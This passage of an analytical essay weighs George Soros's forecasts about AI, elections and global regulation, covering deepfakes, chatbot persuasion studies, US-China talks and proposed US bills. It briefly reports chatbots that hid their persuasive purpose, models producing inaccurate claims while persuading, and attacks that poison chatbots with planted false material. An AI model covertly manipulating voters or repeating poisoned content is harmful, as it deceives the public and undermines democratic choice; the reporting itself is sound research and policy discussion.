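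Trust is the hardest of the four to judge. Stockwell also reported that some people were unsure whether election material they saw online was genuine. People online claimed that a real Reform UK candidate was an AI invention because his photograph looked edited, and he received abuse. In the United States, people claimed that Biden's televised withdrawal from the race was fake. Politicians can exploit such doubts by dismissing real, embarrassing recordings as AI-generated, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

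The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy. If so, warnings like Soros's could also do harm. Margetts (2024), in *The AI election that wasn't*, cites a Turing Institute survey in which about 6% of respondents remembered seeing a political deepfake, while over 90% worried about what deepfakes might do to trust or public opinion. British trust in politicians was already very low for reasons that had little to do with AI, so it is hard to isolate the effect of either deepfakes or warnings.

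### Chatbots that persuade

Newer experiments avoid the comparison problem by randomly assigning people to conditions. They also test a different danger from the one Soros described, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections, while a deepfake shows everyone the same thing.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models and then rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version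 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced a difference of 11.8 points. In two comparisons, a conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

The experiments also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. Telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a basic instruction. Extra training for persuasion lifted a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of a leading commercial model. A campaign would therefore not need the best model or personal data on each voter to persuade people.

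The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, an author of the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies were not more compelling than the truth. More likely, a model instructed to produce many claims runs out of well-supported ones and starts producing weaker ones. This extends Soros's worry about disinformation, because the falsehoods are a by-product of persuasion even when no one sets out to make anything up.

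*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by a second team, led by Hause Lin. Before the 2024 vote, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and opponents moved more than existing supporters. The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

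Lin's smaller effects are probably a better guide to national elections than Hackenburg's, because people have firmer views about Trump than about most of the 707 policy questions in Hackenburg's study. Lin's team recorded double-digit shifts on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which fewer voters had settled opinions.

Even a shift of 2 to 3 points on such a scale does not mean a shift of 2 to 3% of the vote, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for Trump. The effect also fades. About a third of it remained a month later, or roughly one point at most. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and heard no reply from the other side. In a campaign, people can close the chat, and both parties can run chatbots, whose effects may partly cancel out.

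A chatbot's effect on an election depends as much on how many voters it reaches as on how persuasive it is. If a campaign's chatbot talked to 5% of voters and switched the votes of 2% of them, it would change 0.1% of all votes. That would move the margin by 0.2 percentage points, because each switched vote takes one from one candidate and gives one to the other. These figures are invented but not absurd, and on them a chatbot would decide only an extremely close race. Trump won Wisconsin, the closest state of 2024, by about 0.9 points. To overturn that margin at the same rate of persuasion, the chatbot would need to reach nearly a quarter of voters.

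A later study provides some evidence that AI can influence behaviour as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots that hid their persuasive purpose persuaded people to sign real British petitions. Signing a petition during a paid study is still far easier than changing one's vote.

### Elections after 2024

More than 100 national elections were scheduled for 2025, in countries from Argentina to Singapore. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) found that people used AI during these elections for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk. He also described attacks that "poison" chatbots by planting false material where a model will absorb it and repeat it to users. Some political parties made the problem worse.

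*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report by the network-analysis company Graphika, found that AI had also increased the speed and scale at which influence campaigns produce material. Researchers had expected AI to improve quality as well, but the report's subtitle describes the material as "AI slop", a term for low-quality, mass-produced content.

No full count comparable to those for 2024 exists for 2025. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* attributes this to a marked decline in news coverage. That decline would also make any new count hard to interpret, because databases built from press reports record fewer cases when coverage falls, even if the number of fakes does not. All these election studies also predate the American midterms of November 2026, the first nationwide American vote after the persuasion experiments were published, so they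 cannot show whether campaigns there used such chatbots.

### Early or mistaken?

A defender of Soros can say that he was right about the danger but expected it too soon. Margetts wrote after the British election that all the tools for a flood of propaganda already existed, even though the flood had not come. Since then, fakes have become harder to debunk, and experiments have found that chatbots can change people's opinions. But Soros named a date and used it to argue that the problem was urgent. Anyone can defend a failed forecast by moving its date back, so this defence depends on how strong the evidence is that something has changed since 2024.

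Kapoor and Narayanan think the forecast was mistaken because distribution and demand, rather than the supply of falsehoods, limit political deception. Lies were already easy to produce before AI. A fake has to reach people, and those most ready to believe it are mostly partisans who already agree with it. Making fakes easier to produce therefore adds to the competition for the same small audience. The two point out that new AI tools prompted similar alarms in 2019 and 2023, but the predicted wave of fakes did not arrive. Their argument explains the events of 2024 well, including why influential supporters mattered more than bots in spreading the Harris video.

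Kapoor and Narayanan's theory about fake images explains the chatbot experiments less well. They expected opponents to be extremely hard to convince of falsehoods, yet Lin's chatbots had their largest effects on opponents. Both can be true, since most of what the chatbots told people was accurate, and a voter who rejects a crude fake may still be persuaded by a patient argument. But a theory about fake images cannot establish how conversations with chatbots will affect voters.

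A campaign would still have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. In Hackenburg's experiments, conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the participants were paid. This is a much smaller obstacle for a company whose chatbot people already use every day, or for someone who can poison that chatbot's sources. Soros expected malicious outsiders to use convincing forgeries, but if AI does sway an election, it may be more likely to do so through a trusted assistant whose owner or sources favour one side.

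## Can AI be regulated worldwide?

Soros wholeheartedly agreed with the experts who wanted governments to regulate AI, but he thought the effort would fail. He reasoned that anyone who evades the rules gains an unfair advantage, so the rules have to be "globally enforceable". But open and closed societies are in conflict and hold "radically different views on what needs to be regulated and why", so he concluded that global regulation is "unattainable".

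Soros did not specify what kind of rule he had in mind, and companies have more to gain from breaking some rules than others. Secretly training a forbidden model may give a company a lead over its rivals, but ignoring a rule on labelling chatbots gains it very little.

### The incentive to cheat

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, agree to test their most powerful AI models before releasing them. Each can comply or secretly cheat. The table gives invented scores for how well each country does, with A's score first.

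| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A scores 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A scores 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A does better by cheating whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore cheat and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by complying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two democracies with these scores would cheat too, so the result does not depend on a clash between open and closed societies.

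Inspections and penalties can change the result. If B detects cheating with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty of *F* points, A's expected score from cheating falls by *p* × *F*. A does better by not cheating once *p* × *F* is greater than 1. A penalty of 2 points works if the chance of detection is above one half, and a penalty of 4 points works if it is above one quarter. Patchy inspection can therefore be enough if the penalty is heavy, but no penalty works if there is no chance of detection.

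A shared fear of accidents changes the choice in a different way. Suppose untested AI could cause a disaster in both countries, and this risk lowers each country's score by 2 points if at least one cheats. A country that cheats alone now scores 2, less than the 3 it gets when both comply. But if the other country cheats, complying scores −2 and cheating scores −1. Each now prefers to comply if it trusts the other to do the same, and inspections help provide that trust. This works only if both governments take the danger seriously.

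AI is hard to inspect. Satellites can see the large data centres used to train the most powerful models, but outsiders cannot tell what the chips are computing, and a finished model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Even physical goods are hard to track. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, yet in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

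### Must the rules be global?

A government can prevent many harms without other governments' agreement. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act bans some practices, such as building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. American and Chinese companies must comply to sell in Europe, so evading the rules does not give them the easy advantage that Soros feared. But the Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and it does not cover Chinese police using domestic software in China.

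Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Sylvia Barmack wanted democracies to use their markets to influence closed societies too. Their article appeared beside Soros's essay in Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2023 collection of commentaries. They agreed with Soros that "oppressive authoritarian regimes" were unlikely to cooperate on standards, especially for surveillance tools. But they argued that democracies could play "economic hardball" and admit only products that fully complied with surveillance safeguards. In the two-country example, this would penalize the other country without needing its consent.

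The proposal should work best on companies that earn much of their money in democracies. It is weaker against China's surveillance industry, which sells to Chinese police and, as Beraja and colleagues found, disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies abroad. The democracies would also have to agree with one another, and Washington and Brussels disagree widely about how to regulate AI.

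Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, rejected Soros's pessimism. He expected AI to improve human welfare, as earlier general-purpose technologies had, and to "brighten the outlook for democracy's long-term survival". In another collection, Project Syndicate's *Into the AI Abyss*, he argued that regulation should address how people use AI rather than whether its development continues. If Strain is right, the lack of worldwide rules matters less, because a country can enforce rules on AI in hiring or lending at home and loses little if its neighbours have none. But such rules offer little protection against a foreign attacker, or against a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it, so Soros's case for wider rules is much stronger for these dangers.

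The other two articles in *The AI Apocalypse?* are about economics. Jim O'Neill, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs Asset Management, doubted the warnings that AI would threaten millions of well-paid jobs and thought it could raise productivity as populations age. Mariana Mazzucato of University College London and Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, feared that AI would widen inequality. They wanted policymakers to guide innovation as well as limit its risks, which assumes that governments can steer AI, something Soros doubted.

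Rules may not need to cover every country, even for dangers that cross borders. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of them. It would have to apply before release, because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it.

### Must rivals share values?

The Cold War is a counterexample to Soros's claim that opposed systems cannot agree on rules. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposite ideas about the purpose of the state, but neither wanted a nuclear war. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors visit its bases.

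The same period also shows that Soros was right to worry about cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. AI is closer to biology than to missiles here, because a data centre, like a laboratory, looks much the same from outside whether its work is harmless or dangerous.

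Soros did not think rivalry ruled out all cooperation. Later in the June essay, he suggested that a Russian defeat in Ukraine and calmer relations between Washington and Beijing might "create room for world leaders to focus on fighting climate change". He did not explain why the two systems could work together on emissions but not on AI.

Soros's claim about values is right for some kinds of AI rules. China's regulations on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". The American constitution's protection of free speech would rule out such a requirement. The Chinese and American governments are also unlikely to agree on limits to state surveillance. They have more in common on accidents, cyberattacks and weapons, and most of their agreements have been about these risks.

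### What governments have agreed

Five months after Soros called global regulation unattainable, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together on the risks, but the declaration created no inspections or penalties.

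In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, both of them recommendations. The United States led the one in March, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the one in July, on helping poorer countries develop AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their affirmation was more specific than the resolutions, but it was a political statement, and neither government can check how the other's command systems work.

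None of these agreements is legally binding. But in September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but China did not. The treaty also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security. The stronger commitments are therefore among open societies, and the texts that include China are weaker, much as one would expect from Soros's argument. But China signed the final declaration of a summit in Paris in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused to.

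### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). They made some progress in Washington in September, when both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House also said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

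US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri went further in Caixin's Chinese-language opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

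The incident channel could ease distrust, but two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but no easier to verify.

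President Trump was the main public opponent of global AI rules in Shenzhen. He said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Soros described the same incentive, but here it kept an open society from accepting rules in the first place. Xi had less to lose by calling for coordination, since a country that is behind can gain from rules that slow the leader, and his call does not show that China would accept foreign inspectors.

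China's cabinet, the State Council, also listed a draft of a broader AI law in its legislative plan for 2023. Domestic rules would not bind American companies outside China, but they could make a later agreement easier if both countries tested models for the same dangers.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring more countries into an agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

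- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent checks would address the incentive to cheat most directly, provided the experts had access to both Chinese and American companies. The experts would also need reliable tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These limitations give governments a reason to cooperate,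 but they also restrict what inspectors could certify.

The compact is still only a proposal. Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). Trump had rejected global rules only 11 days before Burnham's announcement. G20 declarations also need consensus and have no legal force. Burnham's government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If Soros is right that such agreement is unattainable, waiting for it could leave Britain without a domestic law too.

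### Congress and the "AI Bill of Rights"

Soros also predicted that Congress would "have difficulties in enacting anything like an 'AI Bill of Rights'". The phrase came from a blueprint that Biden's White House published in October 2022. The blueprint set out five protections for the public, including data privacy and protection from discrimination by algorithms, but had no legal force. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Congress had not made these rules law, so Trump could easily revoke the order, and he did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

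The forecast has held up, as Congress has passed nothing as broad as the blueprint. It did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by September 2026. In the Senate, one member wanted an AI "kill switch" and another a ban on superintelligence, but senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of the bills was advancing.

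Pressure on Congress has grown since. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, ARI (2026), or Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined other advocacy groups in asking for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. The groups argued that companies' transparency commitments "are ultimately only voluntary". By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ in how much control they would give the government:

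- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to test models.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent testers but would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast the capabilities of models grow.

These bills focus on dangerous models, while the blueprint focused on people's rights in everyday uses of AI, so passing one would not quite prove Soros wrong. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. Limits on capability growth would also raise his objection about unfair advantage, since they would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second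 half of 2028, about five years after Soros wrote that AI was "moving much faster than governmental authorities".
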